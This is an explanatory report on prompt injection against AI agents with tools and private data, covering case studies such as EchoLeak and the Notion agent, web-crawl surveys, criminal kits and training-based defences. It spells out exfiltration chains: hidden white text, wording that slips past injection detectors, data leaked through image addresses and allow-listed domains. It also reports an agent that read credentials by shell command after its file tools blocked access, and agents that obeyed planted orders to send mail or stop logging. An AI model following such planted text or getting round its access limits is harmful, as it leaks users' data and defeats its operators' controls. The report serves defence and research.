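# Prompt-injection resilience in AI systems that handle untrusted content and sensitive data

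## What prompt injection is and why access to sensitive data raises the stakes

Prompt injection is an attack in which text placed in a language model's input makes the model follow instructions that its developer or user did not give. The damage it can do depends on what the model can access. A chatbot with no tools can write something false or embarrassing. An agent is a language model connected to tools so that its output causes actions, such as reading files or sending messages. A prompt injection can make an agent give away sensitive data, which is information whose disclosure would harm someone or breach a duty, such as personal data, trade secrets and passwords.

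Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read the company mailbox, open contract files and fetch web pages. A purchasing manager asks it each morning to summarise the new mail. One day, an email from an unknown sender contains an ordinary sales pitch followed by instructions for the assistant to open a supplier's contract and then fetch a page from the attacker's server, using a web address that includes the contract's prices. If the model complies, the server logs the address and the manager sees a normal summary. Security engineers call this exfiltration, the movement of data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. The attacker needed no password, and every step used a permission the company had deliberately granted.

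### How instructions and outside text become one sequence

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form, and predicts the next token. It adds that token to the sequence and repeats. Everything the mailbox assistant works with must be in this sequence: the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, and the text of every email the mail tool returns.

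Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, explains how an application joins messages into a single input. The application holds a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A template turns the list into one sequence of tokens, usually with special markers to show where each role begins. These markers are a convention the model learned in training. Two models built on the same base can use different markers, and a model performs far worse with the wrong ones. If the developer leaves off the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

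Nothing deeper in a standard model restores the distinction. Its first layer looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a token gets the same vector wherever it occurs, so "send" in the developer's instructions and "send" in a stranger's email start out identical. The model has to infer from context which one to act on. Later layers mix information across the whole sequence, so the stranger's words feed into the calculation that determines whether the model calls a tool.

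A model can mistake data for instructions even when no attacker is present. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set a model up as an email client, told it explicitly not to act on requests in the emails, and asked it for a summary. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model issued the command to send the confirmation. To measure the problem, they built 9,160 test cases, each with a small extra task whose answer contains a giveaway word, such as "murder" for a question about what a group of crows is called. They placed the extra task once among the instructions and once in the data. The separation score is the share of cases in which a model left the task alone as data, counting only those in which it performed the task as an instruction. No model scored high, and prompt engineering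 and fine-tuning either failed to help much or made the models less useful.

Those models are now old, and newer ones ignore many planted commands, but researchers worry about how they recognise them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical text inside different role markers so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. The style of the text outweighed its markers: passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability when the markers were correct, 83% when there were none, and 85% when everything was inside the markers for user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents exfiltrate data, the share that worked rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion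 about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can make a model perfectly distinguish trusted from untrusted text while both pass through the same vectors and layers. If a detector has to judge from an internal representation whether the text behind it was trusted or untrusted, and both are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations are, from 0 if they coincide to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time.

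The raw token vectors of instructions and emails are certain to overlap somewhat, because the two share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that there is also overlap in the deeper layers, which take context into account, and their theorem depends on this assumption. The findings of Ye and colleagues give the assumption some support. Even if it holds, the theorem rules out a guarantee but does not establish how rare failures could become.

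A change to the architecture can help. In ASIDE, the application labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees, which makes the two kinds distinct from the first layer on. In models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, this lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of planted instructions, but only from 45% to 36% on another. Most deployed systems rely on weaker measures, such as delimiters around outside text and warnings in the prompt. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, with the qualifier "if attainable".

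### The comparison with SQL injection, and the confused deputy

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) documents a private report of the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) recounts how the public learned of it that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was given a text to translate but followed instructions inside it instead. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

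Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds its query by inserting whatever a visitor typed, such as a username, directly into a command. A visitor can then type characters that end the name early and begin a command of their own. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database a command with an empty slot and supplying the username separately. The database then treats whatever fills the slot as a value.

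Willison hoped that language models could likewise have parameterised prompts, with instructions in one parameter and blocks of data in others. But an OpenAI model that already accepted the instruction and input separately was still vulnerable to injection through the input. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023, he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to implement on the architecture of the time.

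The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since warned developers against relying on the analogy with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued that a database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Marking the data, or training the model to favour instructions, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes the narrower and more easily defended claim that training may well lower the risk, but cannot guarantee limits on what outside text may authorise unless the system records the text's origin outside the token sequence, in a form that an attacker cannot forge.

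David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a privileged program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records. According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from both its owner and its user and had no way to keep the two apart.

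Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler could then write the user's debugging output only to that file. The mailbox assistant is in the compiler's position, since it opens contracts with the company's authority while reading text that any sender can write. But it lacks the compiler's fixed code, in which a programmer can specify which authority each action uses. For this reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a cure.

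### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In Goodside's examples, the attacker typed the text into the model's prompt himself, which is direct injection. The attack on the mailbox assistant is indirect prompt injection, in which the injected text is written by someone other than the user and reaches the system through content it reads during a task, such as an email, web page or file. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this indirect form, defining the attack as the work of a third party and comparing it to phishing.

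Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a test assistant on GPT-4 that could search, fetch web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes, all with mock data. They also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat. Their taxonomy covers information theft, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service. In one demonstration, a planted email made the assistant forward its instructions to everyone in the address book, spreading like a computer worm. These were proofs of concept without measured success rates, but they established that an attacker could reach a model using only the content it reads.

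Jailbreaking is a different problem, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules, for example by producing a recipe for napalm. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as embarrassing output that doesn't concern them. The defences also differ. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to protect the mailbox assistant, because requests to open a contract and fetch a web page are harmless when the manager makes them, and only their source makes them wrong. The categories can overlap, however. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's text impersonates a more privileged role, such as the developer's.

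### The lethal trifecta in the mailbox assistant

In that June 2025 essay, Willison called three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any input that someone without authority over the system could have written or altered. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes attacks in similar terms, taken from conventional security analysis. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

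Each of the assistant's three tools can have two of the three properties. The mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers. Contract files are confidential, but the other party may have drafted them. Fetching a web page brings in untrusted text, and the request itself can carry data out, so the assistant can leak data even if it can't send mail.

**Without private data.** The company would have to withdraw the contract files and, because the mail itself holds secrets, point the assistant at a mailbox with nothing confidential in it, perhaps one for press enquiries. An attacker could then steal nothing confidential through an injected instruction, but could still use one to falsify the summary or add a fraudulent link to it. If the company later added a tool for sending mail, an attacker could trigger a wider range of unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT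 Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

Injections on the open web often have aims other than theft. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-facing servers, and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors and 1,500 to manipulate reputations. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed injections with subtler wording.

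**Without untrusted content.** Untrusted content is the hardest property to remove. Blocking outside senders and the open web would still leave messages from colleagues, most of whom have no authority over the assistant either. Under a strict definition, the assistant would have almost no mail left to summarise. Even if the company removed all untrusted content, the assistant could still misread a legitimate instruction, and an employee could still use direct injection to get at contracts they have no right to see. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, untrusted text saved earlier could also continue to distort its answers. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reports that a planted falsehood may resurface weeks later, although so far mainly security researchers have demonstrated the technique.

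To cut off outward communication, the company would have to remove web fetching and also stop the assistant's answers from loading images or showing links, because each of these can send a request to an outside server. The contract prices could then no longer be sent out automatically, but the assistant might still get the manager to send them. In a test by Greshake and colleagues, Bing Chat got a name from a user who was posing as a journalist, then urged the user to follow a link with the name encoded in it.

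Manipulated answers can also harm a company without leaking any data. An injected instruction could make the system misstate a contract's notice period or leave one sender's emails out of a summary. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a French press report from October 2026, relays a case in which AI agents were reading a company's security logs. Attackers put an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, telling the agent to stop logging their address for ten minutes. The agent obeyed, and the attack went unrecorded. The report's source is a security vendor's technical director, who did not name the company.

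### Three views of where protection should come from

One view, which OpenAI's work on its browser agent illustrates, is that protection should come mainly from the model, through training to resist injected instructions and monitoring to catch the attacks it misses. Another view, which David C holds, is that developers should expect the model to be fooled at times and build the surrounding system to limit the damage it can then do. A third is that the model should have access to sensitive data only when the task requires it, so that a successful attack exposes little data.

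## How injected text has led to leaks of private data

A leak through indirect prompt injection has five stages, all of which must succeed. An attacker plants text, the system reads it, the model accesses sensitive data, the model puts that data into something that leaves the system, and the attacker collects the data.

### From planted text to collected data

Attackers rarely need to break into a system to plant instructions, because many systems accept text from anyone. Willison (2026) keeps a running catalogue of these attacks. In one, researchers at Noma Security typed their instructions into the public web form that Salesforce customers use to collect enquiries from potential buyers. In another, Zenity Labs put instructions in a support request, which a company's software can automatically turn into a ticket that a coding assistant later reads. Others hid text on a web page in letters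 one pixel high, or in a picture in letters too faint for a person to notice.

The text then has to reach the model. Often this happens through a routine request, such as when a user asks for a summary of an inbox that contains the attacker's email. An assistant that searches a large store of documents is harder to attack, because it retrieves only passages related to the user's question, so the attacker has to guess what the user will ask.

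The attacker doesn't need to know where the sensitive data is, because the model can look for it. The request in Zenity's ticket described what an access token looks like and gave it an innocent name, because models often refuse explicit requests to steal keys. The security company PromptArmor tested Antigravity, Google's coding tool, with a web page containing injected instructions to collect cloud credentials. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to the file that held the credentials, so the model read it with a shell command instead.

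The model usually writes the data into a web address, as in the mailbox example, and the attacker collects it from the server's log.

### Why the outgoing channels look normal

Injected text often leaks data through the address of an image. Chat applications let a model include images in its answers, and the user's browser loads each image without waiting for a click, sending any data in the image's address to the server named there. Web pages and newsletters routinely load outside images, so the extra request attracts no attention. Willison describes a test of the email assistant Superhuman in which a user asked for a summary of recent mail, and an injected email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to the attacker's Google Form. The application allowed images from Google's documents domain, and a Google Form on that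 domain stores data that arrives in a web address.

Web requests from a browsing agent also look ordinary, because its job is to fetch pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes ShadowLeak, an attack by the security company Radware on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A single email with instructions in white or tiny text could make the agent add data from the user's Gmail inbox to a web address and open that address. The request came from OpenAI's cloud, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen it. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses, but Radware found a way around that rule, and OpenAI blocked that workaround in December 2025.

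Search queries can leak data because a search tool has to send the user's words to an outside service. A query full of client names looks like research on those clients.

Messages can leak data even when they go only to the user. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could email the user's own inbox without approval, presumably because such emails seem harmless. Researchers had it send the user a message containing an externally hosted image, and the data leaked when the user opened the message.

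The same attack also targeted shared files. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, can create download links that work without a login, and an attacker who obtained such a link could download the file directly. PromptArmor used file uploads against Claude Cowork, a similar agent from Anthropic that could contact only a short list of domains. Anthropic's own domain was on the list, so the researchers had the agent upload the user's files there under the attacker's account, and anyone monitoring the network would have seen an Anthropic product contacting Anthropic's domain.

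An observer could have recognised any of these thefts only by reading the contents of the request and knowing that the user had never asked for it.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider take a company's data by sending one email to an employee. Copilot answers employees' questions with material it retrieves from their mailbox, OneDrive, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email them. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) dates the discovery to January 2025, when Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, built a first version of the attack and reported it to Microsoft. The fullest account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* by Ravia (2025), one of the discoverers.

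The email first had to get past a prompt injection probe, a detector that flags text reaching the model that looks like an injected instruction. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the probe let the email through. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of training data. Injected instructions can be about almost any topic, in almost any tone or language, and good collections of real ones are scarce.

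Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Retrieval systems often turn each passage into a vector and select the passages closest to the user's question, so a short email is retrieved only for a narrow range of questions. The researchers wrote a long email that the system would split into passages. They presented each passage as a guide to a different staff matter, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions in each one. They didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked, but Copilot fetched the email in response to questions on various topics.

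The instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context, which could include the chat history, every document Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The information the attacker got would therefore have depended heavily on what the employee had been asking about.

The researchers needed several attempts to get the data out. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them. The user would still have had to click a link, so the researchers switched to an image. The Copilot page loaded images only from an allow-list, a fixed list of permitted domains, so the researchers searched those domains for a service that would forward a request. One in SharePoint worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but another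 in Teams had no such condition. The image's address contained the data, which reached the attacker's server when Teams forwarded the browser's request.

The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question, which is why Aim called the attack "zero-click". The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't list it as a source. According to Ravia, administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

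Ravia says the central fault was what Aim calls an "LLM scope violation", in which an email from outside the organisation directed the model to data from inside it. His comparison with conventional software essentially describes Hardy's confused deputy. He also argues that existing public guardrails don't stop such attacks. Aim had a commercial interest in that conclusion because it had developed its own guardrails, but the attack chain did get past four separate safeguards in a widely used product.

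Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, Information Security Buzz reports. The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities the following month. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the version of the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. In GCVE's copy of the entry, *CVE-2025-32711*, Microsoft classes the flaw as a form of injection and marks the product as a hosted service, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's advisory stated that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft was better placed than its customers to know, since the final version of the attack ran through its own Teams servers.

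### The Notion 3.0 agent

Notion is an application where companies keep documents, notes and databases. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added agents that could carry out tasks across a workspace on their own. The security company CodeIntegrity soon staged a leak, as The Decoder describes in *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025).

Schneier's *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* describes an attack that began with a PDF disguised as a customer feedback report. The PDF also contained instructions in white text on a white background, written to resemble an internal work procedure. When a user uploaded the file and asked the agent to summarise it, the instructions told the agent to take names, companies and revenue figures from a client list and join them into one string. The agent added the string to an address on the attacker's server and entered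 that address as a query in its web search tool. Because the tool could contact outside addresses, the search sent the client data to the attacker.

This attack required more from the user than EchoLeak did, because someone had to bring the file into the workspace. But people often upload outside documents, and nobody had to approve the search that sent the data out. The client list was only one example of what the agent could reach. Notion's agents could also connect to services such as Gmail, GitHub and Jira, each of which holds private data and can bring in text from strangers.

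CodeIntegrity ran the demonstration on Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time. One successful staged attack doesn't show how often the attack would fail, and newer models may resist the same PDF. Schneier blamed the design of such systems more than Notion's product. He argued that any AI that may encounter hostile input is vulnerable, and that Notion was not the only company deploying one.

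Notion responded on 22 September. It upgraded its detection to catch more kinds of injected text, including text hidden in attachments, and began requiring users to approve suspicious or model-generated links before an agent opened them. Administrators could set a central policy on links or turn off the agents' web access. Notion's *Custom Agents security features* now specifies that an agent pauses and asks for confirmation if it generates an address that was not in the user's prompt. Elsewhere in its guidance, Notion warns that smaller models may be more vulnerable and acknowledges that no system offers perfect protection.

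Data could still leak after the first round of fixes. In January 2026 PromptArmor reported a leak that began with hidden text in a job applicant's CV, according to the summary *Notion AI* (2026). Notion's AI agent added an image to the company's hiring tracker and wrote the tracker's contents into the image's address. Notion asked the user whether to trust the address, but the browser had already requested the image, so the data leaked even if the user refused.

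### Injections on the public web

Researchers staged all of these leaks. To find out what other people are planting, several teams have searched the open web, where injected text is easiest to observe.

The most detailed count comes from an April 2026 study by Khodayari and colleagues. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions in two server databases and about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the 31,206 candidates, labelling similar ones in groups, and confirmed 15,387 as injections. They found injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages searched, or about eight per million.

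Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were meant to extract data, and these came from 10 hosts. Nine were requests for a system's standing instructions, and four were requests for secrets. The most common aim, with 8,469 cases, was to make a model produce garbage, such as strings of random numbers. Site operators had put roughly four-fifths of the Common Crawl injections into their own sites, often in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display. Where the Internet Archive had a copy of the page from a year earlier, that copy already contained the injection in 66% of cases.

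| What the injection was meant to do | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade an AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information from AI systems | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulate reputations or recommendations | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

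*Counts from Khodayari and colleagues. An injection can have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.*

When the researchers had 13 models summarise a sample of the affected pages, few obeyed the planted text. Small models reading plain text were the most susceptible, at 8%. The test did not cover agents with tools and private data.

The low count for data theft is good evidence that few people are placing data-stealing injections on public pages for any agent that happens to visit. It is much weaker evidence about targeted theft. The EchoLeak email and the Notion PDF would never have appeared in a web crawl, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their data may underrepresent pages behind a login. They also point out that a site can show an injection only to AI agents and serve everyone else a harmless page. Willison's catalogue includes an attack of this kind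 on Claude, which he described in July 2026. Ayush Paul had built a site that showed its instructions only to visitors identifying themselves as Claude's page-fetching tool. Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer by following a series of links. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

In a study from April 2026, Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections. It matched known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and had people review the results. Most of the injections it found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to win better search placement, or efforts to keep AI agents away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data. The example Google published was a site author's experiment, and the company saw no significant use of the advanced exfiltration methods that researchers had published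 in 2025.

Google found that its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But as Khodayari and colleagues note, Google did not estimate how common injections were overall, so the increase could amount to very few pages.

Security companies have found more threatening examples. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten that Forcepoint researchers found on live websites. One was a request for a secret API key, a credential that lets a program use a paid service. Another gave full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and Forcepoint inferred from the detail that the author meant it for immediate use. The company also found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling, but neither it nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign,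 according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026).

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that attackers are now using the technique. Its main example is a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it, but the team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad-checking system. These attackers seem to want money at least as much as data. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text that pushed agents towards cryptocurrency payments.

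### Criminal tools and confirmed thefts

Criminals have begun to sell tools for the targeted attacks that a web crawl can't find. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in summer 2026, describes subscriptions on closed forums from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with injected instructions, and several of the samples are designed to steal private data. One is an ordinary-looking non-disclosure agreement with a hidden instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. A malware-scanning service did not flag the file. However, Proofpoint doubts that an agent would act on text in that part of a PDF, so the tools may not work yet.

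Unlike the Notion attack, an attack through a calendar may not need the user to open anything. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant asked about the day's meetings may read the attacker's text. The sample that Proofpoint examined contained instructions for the agent to upload financial data and then delete the instructions themselves.

Interest on the forums is growing, though it is hard to tell how much of it concerns prompt injection. The security company Bitsight followed 16 forums from February to August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rose by 67%. That figure combines all three subjects, and criminals also discuss agents as tools for their own use.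 In one post, a forum member described using a browser agent to breach a company's Notion account, which is different from tricking the company's own agent.

Few thefts by prompt injection with an identifiable victim are on public record. Proofpoint wrote that the vast majority of reporting on the subject was based on research and speculation rather than observed exploitation. In November 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted that Proofpoint had still not established wide use of the techniques it described. The attack on log-reading agents that Clubic reported had a real but unnamed victim, but it was meant to hide the attackers' activity, and the report mentions no stolen data.

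Some thefts have probably gone unnoticed. A victim of ShadowLeak would have found no trace of the request on its own network, and a victim of EchoLeak would have seen a normal answer from Copilot. But Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little incentive to attack AI systems while deceiving people still works so well, and expects more of them to do so as companies deploy more applications worth targeting.

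## The view that models can be trained and monitored to resist injection

OpenAI and Anthropic both start from what people want agents to do. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that an agent is useful when it can browse, complete tasks and work with its user's own data, and that any page it visits may contain an attack. The mailbox assistant would be of little use without access to the mail or the contracts, so on this view the model has to read everything and work out whose instructions to follow.

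That judgement is hard to make with fixed rules, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Willison highlights a 2024 OpenAI paper's point that a model that refuses all instructions in untrusted text may serve its user worse, since some of them are harmless. For example, the manager may well want the assistant to follow an email's request for a reply in French.

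OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker, who hears misleading stories all day and still has to help people. It wants users to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. OpenAI also reports that most attacks it sees on ChatGPT are attempts to send a secret from the conversation to a third party, and that in most cases it knows of, they fail because the trained model refuses. Those cases don't include successful attacks that nobody noticed.

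Anthropic and OpenAI claim that training and monitoring can keep lowering the failure rate and making attacks harder. But Anthropic calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem", and OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve it.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

OpenAI trains its models to prioritize instructions by their source, using a ranking it calls the instruction hierarchy. System messages from the model's provider come first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally anything a tool returns, including emails and web pages. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the idea in 2024 with three levels, and the company later added the developer level.

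Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all responses the model could give, and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting from the top. The model works its way down the roles:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

A lower role can therefore narrow the choice of responses but can't overturn anything a higher role has settled. If the developer has forbidden the mailbox assistant to send mail, the assistant can't treat an instruction in an email as permission to send it.

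Read literally, though, the rule would not have stopped the attack on the purchasing manager. The manager asked for a summary, and the planted email asked the assistant to open a contract and fetch a web page. One response can do both, so the instructions don't conflict and the lower one stands. The ranking protects the contract only if a higher message rules out such actions, or if the model interprets a request for a summary as excluding them. Wallace and colleagues' proposal relies on the second condition. As Willison describes it, the model learns to consider whether a lower instruction fits the goals of the higher ones. This takes interpretation, which the model has to learn from examples.

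The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three problems with this method. A model may fail a test because the task is too hard, even though it understood which instructions took priority. If the grader is another model, it makes mistakes too. The model being trained may also learn to refuse everything because refusals score well.

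Guo and colleagues built their training tasks around these problems. The tasks are easy, such as including a given word in every answer or keeping a PIN secret, and a short program can check the result. Some tasks reword a harmless request to look forbidden and count a refusal as a failure. A second model, with no safety training, acts as the attacker and writes a lower-ranked message meant to break the rule. It tests the message on the current version of the model being trained, then revises it until it runs out of attempts.

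They trained GPT-5-Mini this way and then paid 127 people to attack it. Those who broke a given target shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model, up from 33. The training also carried over to injections in tool outputs. The trained model resisted 100% of these attacks on an internal OpenAI test, up from 44%, and 91% on a public benchmark, up from 88%.

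Both of those tests used attacks written in advance. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against a frozen copy of the improved model, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed as training went on. Improving the model's resistance also lowered its win rate in chat comparisons against an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference from 46% to 40%, though its science and mathematics scores held up.

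### Training with marked data slots

Two academic methods, StruQ and SecAlign, pursue the same goal in a different way. They keep the user's instruction and outside text in separate slots, like the parameterised prompts Willison had hoped for, and train the model to obey only the instruction slot. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) classes both as ways of reshaping the data on which a model learns to follow instructions. StruQ trains the model on examples with an injection in the slot for outside text and teaches it to give the correct answer anyway. SecAlign gives the model two answers to each example, one that serves the user and one that obeys the injection, and trains it to prefer the first.

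Both methods relied on injections that people wrote by hand or from templates, and a later version of SecAlign gave much less protection against injections that were revised in response to the agent's behaviour. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle email, bank accounts and travel bookings. Across five fixed attacks, the average success rate per test case fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. An adaptive attack, which used a search to revise its injection up to 248 times per scenario, succeeded in five of 40 scenarios with the defence and seven without it. With the defence, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 40% to 30%.

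### Adversarial training and GPT-Red

In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on attacks that succeeded against it or its predecessors. Anthropic places injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, including when they sound urgent or official. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would react, including its private reasoning. Outsiders never see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over real ones. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks that succeed against the current one, and has released at least one of them to all Atlas users.

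OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a much larger effort. GPT-Red is a model trained for red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI used as much computing power on it as on some of its largest training runs of this kind, and keeps it in-house.

GPT-Red learned by self-play alongside a varied group of defender models. It earned a reward whenever it caused a valid failure, such as a successful injection. A defender earned its reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so it could not earn the reward by refusing to work. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones. Each training scenario had a threat model that defined what the attacker controlled and what counted as success. For example, GPT-Red might control part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output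 of a tool.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios and targets that were not in its training. In a replica of a 2025 red-teaming arena for indirect injection, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. This measure favours an attacker that can keep trying indefinitely, but the gap is very wide.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent built by Andon Labs. It received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy. Against the live agent, it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the machine order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. In a third test, GPT-Red attempted ten data-theft scenarios against OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens than an ordinary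 GPT-5.5 prompted to attack.

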